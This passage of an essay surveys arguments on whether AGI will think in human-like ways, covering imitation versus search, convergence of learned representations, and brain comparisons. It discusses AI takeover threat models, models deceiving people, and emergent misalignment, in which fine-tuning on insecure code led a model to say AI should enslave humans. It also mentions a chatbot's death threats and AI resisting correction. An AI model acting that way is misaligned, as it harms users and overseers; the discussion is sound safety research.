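| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷-fold | 156.1 |
| Human feedback | 1% | 10-fold | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 30-fold | 4.9 |

One bit is one doubling of the probability, so a stage that raises it from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) bits. For pretraining this is log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156. The three stages add up to 164.4 bits, and pretraining supplies 95% of them. This is less than the 99% Byrnes states, but it still supports his view that pretraining contributes most of the improvement. The remaining 8 bits still raise the model's success rate 300-fold, from finding the proof once in a thousand attempts to three times in ten.

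How much the 95% figure matters depends on what the bits measure. The starting figure of 10⁻⁵⁰ is roughly the chance of producing one particular string of 11 tokens by picking at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. For a particular proof 1,000 tokens long, the starting chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰. If the later figures stayed the same, pretraining would supply more than 99.9% of the bits, even though nothing about how the model found the idea of the proof had changed. A correct proof can be worded in many ways, which makes the starting chance less tiny. But most of the bits still go towards writing readable mathematics instead of gibberish, so a model that writes fluent but wrong proofs already has nearly all of them.

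RLVR contributes a larger share on harder problems. Suppose that pretraining and human feedback leave a model able to find a certain proof only once in a trillion attempts, and that RLVR raises this to 30% by working up through easier problems. RLVR then contributes 38 bits, and the earlier stages' share falls to 77%. Byrnes calls his claim a rule of thumb that could stop being true if RLVR grows enough, and he says people should then worry more about language models deceiving them.

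In 2025 he had two further reasons to think the later stages changed little. Training on human feedback uses much less computing power than pretraining and penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. RLVR uses more, but he believed that most of that computing power went into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the weights. Readers objected that AI companies were expanding RLVR quickly, so findings about early reasoning models might not apply to later ones, and this objection has become stronger since.

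Counting bits also doesn't directly show how a system thinks. Byrnes takes his figures to show that later training favours some of the patterns a model learned in pretraining over others, and does not build new patterns from scratch. If so, each step in the model's working would be one that a person might have written. But a model that chooses between two ordinary steps at each of 100 points has about 10³⁰ possible routes, and people have tried hardly any of them. Training that rewards successful routes could settle on one that, as a whole, is unlike anything a person would write.

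### Does imitating people take human thinking?

The argument depends on the assumption that a system that learns human skills by imitation also learns to think like a human. Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's essay on the reasons to expect ruin from AGI, rejects this. He argues that a system does not have to be a human to model humans, just as it does not have to be a cloud to model clouds. He suggests that people easily mistake "the AI models humans" for "the AI is basically a human" because the system and the thing it models are both intelligent. In his view, human thinking depends on a lot of complicated machinery in the brain, which a system would not acquire simply by growing up among people.

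In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that developers train GPT models to imitate humans. Another replied that predicting the next token seemed unlikely to lead to thinking that resembled "very smart humans thinking smart-human-shaped thoughts". They could both be right, because the objection is about the training objective and the reply is about the mechanism. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku did addition, it gave an answer and an explanation like a person's but used a method unlike a person's.

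One arithmetic example is not much evidence about reasoning in general. Bensinger's broader claim is that *most* ways of imitating people well involve an alien process. This matters only if training is about equally likely to find any of them. Quintin Pope replied on Twitter that gradient descent is more likely to find some kinds of low-error network than others. Counting the possibilities therefore cannot show whether the likelier ones are human-like.

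In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives a reason to expect alien thinking: text can be much harder to predict than to write. For example, a hash function scrambles a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a list of codes, each followed by the text it came from, but to predict that list, a model has to recover each text from its code.

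Someone who misplays a chess opening only has to make the mistake, but a system that predicts the person's moves well has to anticipate which mistake they will make. Yudkowsky compares the system to an actress playing a character who is less skilled at something than she is. He concludes that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking the way humans do.

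His examples show that the training objective can reward a model for exceeding the skill of the people who wrote the text, but they don't show how an actual model will think. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the essay a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that GPT models are predictors and not imitators, and the modest one is that developers train them on a prediction task.

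Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that human brains also work to minimise errors in predicting what they will see and hear. Done perfectly, that task would be just as hard as predicting the internet. Brains and language models both have limited resources, so what they learn depends on which predictions are worth the effort. Predicting someone's random slips would waste a model's capacity, but the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that led to it. On this view, limited resources can make a model's thinking more human or less so, and the training objective does not decide which.

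Paul Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no special skill.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT models are best thought of as predictors and will probably think in very unhuman ways. But he separated two possibilities. A model might do its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or it might do that thinking *via* predicting what a human would say. He suggested a comparison to tell them apart:

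- Ask the model directly how a news story will turn out.
- Ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and see what that person concludes.

If the second forecast is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, because models also know things about news stories that people don't. A perfect predictor would hardly need the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before any model was nearly perfect.

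Models solve hard problems better when they write out their working, known as chain of thought, which suggests that a good deal of their ability comes from copying human steps. But each extra token also gives the model more computation, which could help even if the words did not matter. Still, Christiano's distinction explains how Bensinger could be right about the network's internal calculations while much of the reasoning a model writes out follows a human pattern.

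Byrnes objects to the actress comparison for a different reason. In people, expecting something and deciding what to do about it are separate, so an actress can know what her character would say and choose whether to say it. He argues that a pretrained model's prediction is its output, with no separate process choosing what to do with it. This is a good reason to doubt that a base model has hidden aims of its own. But it doesn't refute Bensinger, because the calculation that produces the prediction could still be entirely unlike a human's.

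### Would a good imitator ever stop acting human?

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind draw almost the opposite lesson from imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people probably would not take control of the world and let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. Since training pushes the system to become indistinguishable from a human, more capable imitators should be less likely to behave this way.

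Cohen and Hutter then address six counterarguments. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might mistake skilled human work for perfect planning and start planning perfectly itself. They answer that the learner has to explain all of its data. To make this mistake, it would need a clumsy theory in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few. Even very careful human work, such as agonising over the wording of a paper for hours, is easy to tell apart from seizing all the world's resources to make sure the paper is good.

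Another argument, from Yudkowsky, is that a system must contain a planner to imitate people who make plans, and that this planner might discover that taking over would best serve its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner must be given a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. If the system is imitating someone who wants to manufacture computers, its planner might work out which emails to send. That list of emails is part of a calculation, and the argument doesn't explain why the system would send them for purposes of its own. They add that people plan rather lazily, so a system that predicts people has little use for a planner that considers every possible means.

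This is a strong case about behaviour, but it is compatible with a very strange mechanism. Cohen and Hutter even suppose, for the sake of argument, that a goal-directed part appears inside the imitator, and argue only that it would not take over the system's behaviour. If they are right, an imitator's behaviour could be legible even if its mechanism is not.

The case also depends on the model continuing to imitate people well in situations unlike its training data, where it may not do what a person would. Byrnes, who agrees that imitation makes today's models safer, mentions the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. He also notes that internet text differs from human conduct because so much of it is fiction. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only systems that learn by imitation alone, but the leading language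 models are all then trained further with reinforcement learning.

### How far can imitation go?

Even if skills far beyond human level require search, imitation could still take a system somewhat past human level. tailcalled expects it to take a system a bit further than any one person, because the system can learn from the best people in every field at once. A system can also improve on its teachers by leaving out their mistakes. For example, if 60% of experts find the best move in a chess position and the rest choose various others, a model that has learned these frequencies and always plays the most common move will get the position right every time. But this method fails when a worse move is more common among experts than the best one, so it cannot lead to ideas that hardly anyone has had.

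In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter called titotal made the same point about whole games. A future GPT that learned chess only from human games would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. But it would use that understanding to play as Carlsen does, and the chess program Stockfish, whose objective is to win, would easily beat it.

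Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the training records state who won before they list the moves, a good enough predictor could be prompted with a win for White and used to generate White's moves. Those moves would have to fit a win, so they might be better than any human's. titotal conceded that this might beat the best human, but thought the model would still be matching patterns in human games and would use computing power much less efficiently than Stockfish. Shlomi's method shows that there is no sharp line between imitation and search, because asking for a continuation that leads to a stated result is a way of choosing actions by their consequences, as recorded in what happened to other people.

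In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation is not enough, mainly because humanity as a whole has gone far beyond what it was taught, though individual people rarely do. He also argued in 2025 that people invented science and industry with prehistoric brains and without anyone supplying them with training data. An AI that could do the same would need some way to move indefinitely far beyond its initial data.

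AGI by definition only has to do the cognitive work humans do, so how the argument applies to it depends on which work that includes. If AGI only has to do the work of a typical accountant or programmer, imitation with a little help might be enough, and the argument wouldn't apply to how AGI thinks. But if the work includes founding new sciences over several generations, AGI has to go far beyond existing data, as humans do, and needs whatever makes that possible.

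In the discussion beneath the essay, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they make scientific progress comparable to humanity's. The models would need to store their discoveries, most likely by changing their weights, so they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, errors would accumulate until the whole system broke down. They would have to test ideas by their consequences. Over the centuries, ideas selected this way would displace what the models had learned in pretraining.

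A reader objected that people in such a box would make progress, so a perfect imitator of people would too. If language models failed, that would only show that they were poor imitators. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but that it cannot imitate well the process that takes Joe from one to the other, at least for a subject missing from its training data. The disagreement is about whether a model can learn how to learn by imitation. Human diaries and laboratory notebooks record parts of the process, but most of it happens in people's heads over months, and little of that is written down.

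Byrnes concludes that either language models will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, or somebody will modify them to draw on the full power of search. In the first case, he thinks they will never reach superintelligence, but another kind of system will. In February 2026 he expected this outcome. That November, Anthropic's Claude helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This makes the second outcome look more likely, because there was no earlier proof for a model to imitate. The proof is no evidence that imitation alone can go that far, since reinforcement learning suits mathematics particularly well.

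### Does search lead away from human thinking?

Even if AGI needs search, it doesn't follow that its thinking *will not* be human-shaped. The premises support only the weaker claim that skills found by search *need not* pass through human thinking. Human thinking is a counterexample to any general rule that search leads to non-human thinking, because on Byrnes's account human brains produced science and technology through search. The same kind of process might lead another system to similar ways of thinking, particularly if it faced similar problems.

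The starting point also matters. AlphaZero started from random play, while a language model enters RLVR with habits learned from human writing. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that models trained this way could become much more goal-directed and still keep human-like goals. Their ways of thinking might also stay human-like, depending on how much of what they learned from human writing survives RLVR. Only experiments on such models can show how much does.

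Future systems may combine sources too thoroughly for the argument to apply. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will have more in common with MuZero than with any language model. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system, learned games by reinforcement learning and planned ahead with its own model of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on *Foom & Doom 2* that if an approach like MuZero's does become dominant, its developers will probably use language models as components. Such a system might get its concepts from human text, its plans from search, and its knowledge of physics from video. Its skills would then have no single source, and people might find some parts of its thinking much easier to follow than others.

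Search does change the pressure on a system's thinking. In pretraining, a model loses accuracy whenever its output departs from what people write. When a program checks only the final answer, any method that succeeds can survive, whether it is strange or familiar to people. This would lead to alien thinking only if strange methods also usually worked better than human ones or took less computation. In chess they sometimes do, though grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's methods.

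## Whether learning from human data gives AI human-like concepts and motives

A rival to the argument from the source of a skill gives more weight to what a system learns from than to how it learns. There may be only a few good ways to divide the world into concepts, in which case any capable learner that studies the world will find roughly the same ones. A system that also studies human writing should come even closer to human concepts. If so, people could expect to recognise much of what an AGI thinks about, even if its learning rule and mechanism were unfamiliar.

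### Three versions of the convergence argument

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defends the version that relies least on human data. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information that helps predict what will happen across the room a minute later. Wentworth calls a summary like this a natural abstraction. It keeps the information about one part of the world that helps predict distant parts and leaves out the rest. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that such summaries exist for most of the physical world, that everyday human concepts mostly match them, and that a wide variety of learners would discover them.

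This is a reason to doubt N. Lawrence's suggestion that people form coarse concepts only because they take in information slowly. If fine detail predicts little, a faster learner would have little use for it either. The hypothesis is most plausible for things like trees and temperatures. Concepts such as "rude" or "fair" depend on what people happen to care about, so a system would probably need to study people to learn them.

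Jacob Cannell, who has compared brains with deep learning since 2015, thinks physics allows only a narrow range of efficient ways to process information, which pushes brains and artificial networks towards similar solutions. He expects language models to be even more similar to brains because people wrote their training text. Engineers often train one network on the outputs of another, a method called distillation, and the new network picks up much of what the first had learned. Cannell regards language models as distillations of the language areas of many human brains, and calls them "extremely human, not alien at all".

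One reader objected that Cannell's argument would also apply to an ideal predictor with the same data and objective but unlimited computing power. Such a predictor could test every possible explanation of the data, and nobody would expect it to represent the world as a person does. Cannell answered that the predictor would in effect recreate human brains. The reader replied that containing simulated people doesn't make the whole model think like them. Cannell's argument therefore seems to apply only to learners with limited resources, which have to take shortcuts and may take the same ones people do.

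Another reader thought a language model would be stranger than alien children who grew up in an orphanage on Earth, watching television and reading the internet. Cannell expected the children to become "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", provided their brains were about as large as ours and had evolved in a roughly parallel way. With that condition, Cannell conceded that the learner matters as well as the data.

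Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that learning processes are simple compared with the data they work on, so most of the differences between trained systems come from the data. The transformer, for example, can learn language, images or sound with almost no modification. He also pointed out that brains and language models both learn mainly by prediction, with some reinforcement learning on top, although AI developers mostly weren't trying to copy the brain. Byrnes would put less weight on this resemblance, because he thinks pretraining turns observations into behaviour in a way no brain does. Pope guessed that a full review of the evidence would favour convergence only slightly or moderately.

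### Measuring whether two networks agree

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testable version of a similar idea, that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph of a cup and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the cup, and a good enough learner might work back to the cup from either one.

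"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that models' representations will converge, partly because each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a system that can do many tasks. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best of those that remain, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They support this with a proof for an idealised world. Suppose that a network learns to give any two observations, a and b, a similarity of

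log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If rain and thunder each occur in 10% of periods, and both occur in 5%, the formula gives ln(0.05 / 0.01), or about 1.6. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pictures of rain and thunder then occur together exactly as often as the words do, so a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only text will learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't pair off so neatly. A sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

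Real networks lay out their internal activity differently, so the researchers compared them by which items each network places close together. For example, six captioned photographs might show a dog, a wolf, a cat, a sofa, a bus and a lorry. In an image network, the dog's two nearest neighbours might be the wolf and the cat. In a language network that reads only the captions, they might be the cat and the sofa. The networks share one of the two neighbours, so the dog scores 0.5. The measure of agreement is the average score over all six items. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.4 here by chance, because each item's two neighbours come from only five others.

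Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across networks, so unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of vision models that had not been trained on text. But the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is due to noise or major differences.

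They also mention a less interesting reason for convergence: AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities. They expect convergence only in systems that do many tasks well, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality as a whole. A program that has only played chess is therefore a poor test of the hypothesis.

### How much agreement survived later tests

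Some similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks regardless of what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to two causes. Wider layers, which contain more numbers, can look similar by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more opportunities to match by chance.

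To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data usually produced. They applied the correction to several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of all the items. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore seem to be more alike in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that their overall arrangements also become more alike.

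Even shared neighbours can make two networks look more alike than they are if the collection is small. If it contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent network. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. With so many cars, the nearest picture may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car. The ten-neighbour score between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall by itself.

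When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement between image and text networks stayed stable as the collection grew. The networks thus share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Missing information in the captions explains only part of the difference, because agreement stopped improving once captions reached around 100 to 250 words.

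Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend, since their agreement with vision models levelled off even as their scores on reasoning tests rose. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied in November that the captions were partly responsible. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what things look like.

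With good captions, some pairs of language and vision networks scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which is explicitly trained to match pictures with text. Pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data scored around 0.5. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their result renews support for the trend in broad categories but does not resolve the disagreement over fine detail. This suggests that people may recognise an AI's category "car" and still be surprised by which cars it treats as alike.

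Networks that learn from the same world may converge, but how fast and in what respects also depends on how they are trained, contrary to the strongest version of the convergence argument. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the data show one world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Next-token prediction doesn't train on such pairs. A text network with 109 million parameters, built with the JEPA method that LeCun favours, agreed with vision networks better than language models 660 times its size did. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity reappear reliably from one training run to the next.

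### Similar concepts, different reasoning

Systems could share concepts and still reason with them differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average CKA score, which measures how similar their internal representations are, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

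Much of the early similarity may come from a shared architecture or from the measure itself, because networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612. The fall to 0.274 is harder to dismiss, but it may not be entirely due to differences in reasoning, because the late layers of a language model prepare the next token and the models in the study had different token vocabularies.

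The models also resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). In mathematics, however, they were more similar when they succeeded, which Usama and Chang suggest is because few methods of calculation lead to the correct answer. If that explanation is right, convergence in reasoning depends on the task, and an AGI might prove theorems the way other systems do but form its judgements about people differently.

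### Language models and brain recordings

Comparing AI models with brain recordings gives more direct evidence of whether they resemble people than comparing them with each other, because artificial networks could agree without any of them resembling a person. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues that if brains and AI models both approach an accurate picture of reality, larger and more capable models should match brains better.

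Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, tested this by recording from electrodes in the brains of ten epilepsy patients while the patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers then gave the transcript to language models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. For each electrode, they fitted a formula that predicted the brain signal at each word from the model's internal activity, and tested it on a part of the podcast they had held back. Predictions improved with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then levelled off. A trained model also predicted the signal much better than the same model with random weights.

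However, a model can predict brain signals well for trivial reasons. Brain signals drift slowly and respond to the timing of words, and a model's internal activity contains so many numbers that some combination of them may track the drift and timing. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reanalysed several sets of recordings with much stricter controls, such as random numbers that drifted at the same rate and model activity shifted to the wrong moment. None of the 146 comparisons between models and brains passed. The method could detect real similarity, since brain recordings from one session did match recordings from another. Jia concludes that prediction scores are not enough to show that language models resemble brains, but doesn't rule out that they could.

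Word order is another weak point for language models. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Many used nearly the same words to say different things, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers measured how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain scans and in various computer models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. On the sentences with shared words, the similarities in language models had a correlation of −0.045 with those in the brain's language areas. A model that ignored word order did worse, at −0.204, and two that explicitly recorded who did what to whom did better, at 0.070 and 0.047.

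All of these correlations are small, and people's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had a correlation with the scans close to zero. The scans may therefore be a poor guide to what people understood. The best computer model also used GPT-4 to label each word's role in the sentence, so a language model can evidently work out who brought what to whom, even if it doesn't store the answer as a brain does.

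Cannell's claim that language models learn the same internal representations as the brain's language areas goes well beyond these results. The results are consistent with a looser resemblance, which is stronger for word meanings than for sentence structure.

### From shared concepts to shared motives

An AI that shared all human concepts could still have different motives. Cannell gives the example of ideal agents that have exactly the same model of the world but receive different rewards. He says they would make different plans and might end up killing one another. He also concedes that a human-like AI would not automatically be safe, since humans are "clearly not aligned by default" with other humans or with humanity as a whole.

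He does see some hope in the training data. Human writing contains plans and value judgements as well as facts, so a model that learns from it may take on human values to some degree, and developers can influence which ones by choosing the text. Pope likewise expects goals that many people pursue in the training data to be much easier to give an AI. He contrasts these with the goal in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, where an AI has to duplicate a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. Hardly anyone has pursued that goal, so there are no examples to learn from.

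### The analogy with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, take a much darker view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, summarised their argument in a December 2025 talk on how human-like the motives of safe AI need to be:

1. Anything like today's methods will give AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
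2. The world such an AI would like best is one that humans would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world.

Evolution is their main reference point for the first step. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it gave us a taste for sugar and sex rather than an overriding desire to pass on genes, so people now eat ice cream and use contraception. By analogy, training an AI to behave well doesn't necessarily make it care about behaving well.

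*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that AI is even less likely than an evolved animal to end up kind. The instructions for building a brain had to fit in a small genome, which had no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. The simplest way for natural selection to produce people who seemed like good friends was to produce people who were good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can teach a model what a loyal friend would say without making the model loyal, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without drinking.

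This shows that a model could learn to predict kindness without becoming kind, but not that it usually will. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias toward simple solutions, although they think natural selection has a much stronger one. Pope has suggested that language models represent themselves and other people with much the same machinery, which might encourage something like empathy. He considers the effect weak, since many people enjoy imagining their enemies' pain.

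Pope mainly objects that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution influenced people's values only indirectly, by shaping the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and each person's values then formed during their lifetime. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so no reward circuit could have attached their desires to it. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that does the thinking, and a language model probably has a concept of human values before training ends.

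Pope explains people's taste for ice cream in the same way. Eating it activates reward circuits that respond to sugar and fat, which makes people more inclined to seek it out. The learning process worked as it should, because it strengthened the behaviour it rewarded. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy, partly because the reward often comes from a learned reward model.

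A reader replied that a lifetime of human learning isn't a very reassuring comparison either, because the brain constantly trains itself to predict what it will see, yet nobody regards accurate visual predictions as the purpose of their life. Pope's criticism therefore removes much of the support from evolution for the first step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but it doesn't show that a trained system will want what its training rewarded.

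### Would alien motives mean catastrophe?

Carlsmith doubts the first step for a related reason. Language models learn from so much human text that human concepts can shape their preferences, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to shape theirs. Chatbots can already play detailed human characters and keep track of human ideas of good and bad. He adds that people who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely should become less worried when later assistants mostly don't.

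He still finds it plausible that AI will have alien motives of some kind, since it is built so differently from humans. He mainly disagrees with what Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this. An AI with alien motives will behave strangely in some unfamiliar situations. To predict catastrophe, one also has to show that it will behave strangely in the situations that matter most, and that it will do so by seeking power. Image classifiers are alien in this sense, since tiny changes to a picture can fool them, but one may still work well on nearly all new pictures.

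Carlsmith thinks the argument for doom assumes that AI will become an all-powerful ruler of the universe, whose values must be exactly right. He would not trust a human in that role either. But developers are mostly trying to build an assistant that follows instructions safely, and nobody has shown that a slight flaw in such an assistant's motives would make it resist correction. He also observed that AI systems were becoming capable enough to scheme but had not yet reasoned that they were aliens with different values and should therefore take over. He said he would change his mind if they started to reason this way.

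An audience member raised the strongest objection to the comparison with image classifiers, which don't search for anything. Two people may agree about almost every ordinary situation, but if each searches hard for the best possible world, they will arrive at unusual options on which they disagree completely. An AI that searches through many plans could likewise find the rare cases where its values differ from ours. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to be afraid. He hopes that AI can treat some actions as off limits, as an honest person refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent five later. But if the AI is also pursuing a long-term goal, it may look for a plan that achieves much the same thing as the forbidden one without technically breaking the rule. How well Carlsmith's hope holds up may depend on how much future systems rely on search.

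### Emergent misalignment as a test case

A 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues bears on both sides of this dispute. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that gives people insecure code without warning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training in one bad habit produces much broader bad conduct.

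In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model had evidently responded to what the examples implied about the assistant's character, not just to the code.

Carlsmith describes the effect as if the model had asked itself what kind of person would write bad code, and then become that person. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for this reading in GPT-4o's internal activity. One pattern that grew stronger after this kind of training also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it.

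This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training gives a model only a tangle of drives unrelated to human concepts. The model's bad habits formed a pattern familiar from fiction, and someone who thought in terms of human characters had a better chance of predicting them than someone who thought only about code. Yet people don't normally develop this way. A programmer who habitually writes careless code doesn't usually start to admire tyrants. Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that the model is still only predicting a villain, as someone might predict a drunk's behaviour without being drunk. That may be true of its inner workings, but if the model carries out the actions it predicts, they do the same damage as a real villain's.

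The experiment also shows why human-like motives might be dangerous. Human writing supplies concepts of cruelty and revenge as well as kindness, and a small amount of training can bring them out. Carlsmith adds that even a decent human character would be in a very odd position as an AI. Developers test it, retrain it and can shut it down, and many of these precautions would be wrong to use on a person. A system that learned from people how to react to such treatment might not react calmly.

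## The objection that low-level mechanics say little about behaviour

Every argument for premise B is an inference from how a system is built or trained to how it will think. One argument is that a language model's thinking must be shallow because it predicts tokens. Another is that it will think like a person because its architecture resembles the brain's, and a third is that its thinking will be alien because gradient descent shaped it. These conclusions can't all be right, and a common objection is that none of them follows from its premise.

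The objection has two halves:

- Systems with the same low-level mechanics can behave very differently.
- Systems with very different mechanics can behave in the same way.

If both are true, people should not expect to predict a system's behaviour from its mechanics alone, or to work out its mechanics from its behaviour alone. In its strongest form, the objection would defeat premise B, because how a system learned would be just another low-level fact. A more modest version is that such facts are less useful than people assume, especially once they have seen the system at work.

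### Marr's three levels

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information:

- the computational level: the problem the system solves, and what an ideal solution would be
- the algorithmic level: the representations and steps it uses to approach that solution
- the implementation level: the physical parts that carry out the steps

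*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts one of Marr's examples, a cash register. The total on a bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and requirements like this one show that the register's problem is addition. At the algorithmic level, the register might add in decimal or binary, and at the implementation level, it might use brass gears or a silicon chip. A shopper can check a bill knowing only that the register adds, but a mechanic has to know about the gears to repair it.

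Each level only partly determines the one below it, since addition doesn't require binary and binary doesn't require silicon. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky applied the same idea to neural networks. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) notes that some researchers proposed that a network whose parts only process numbers could still reason symbolically at a higher level. The same system could then be correctly described as both a neural network and a symbolic reasoner.

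Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level, the highest of the three, because it defines the problem that training pushes the model to solve. Individual neurons and circuits belong at the implementation level. People who raise the objection usually treat "it predicts the next token" as a low-level fact, but it describes the training objective.

"Low-level mechanics" therefore covers both facts about a system's parts and facts about the pressures that shaped it. The objection is stronger against the facts about parts. Brass gears could belong to a clock or a music box, so they reveal little about what a machine does. But if a cash register's maker rejected every machine that got a total wrong, we can predict that the register will add correctly.

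### Multiple realizability

The second half of the objection has a longer history in philosophy. In 1967 Hilary Putnam criticised the theory that pain is a certain physical state of the brain. Octopuses have very different nervous systems from ours, but they seem to feel pain. If they do, pain can't be identical to any one physical state. Putnam proposed defining pain by its role instead, as a state that injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress and avoidance. Philosophers call a state multiply realizable if physically different things can play its role.

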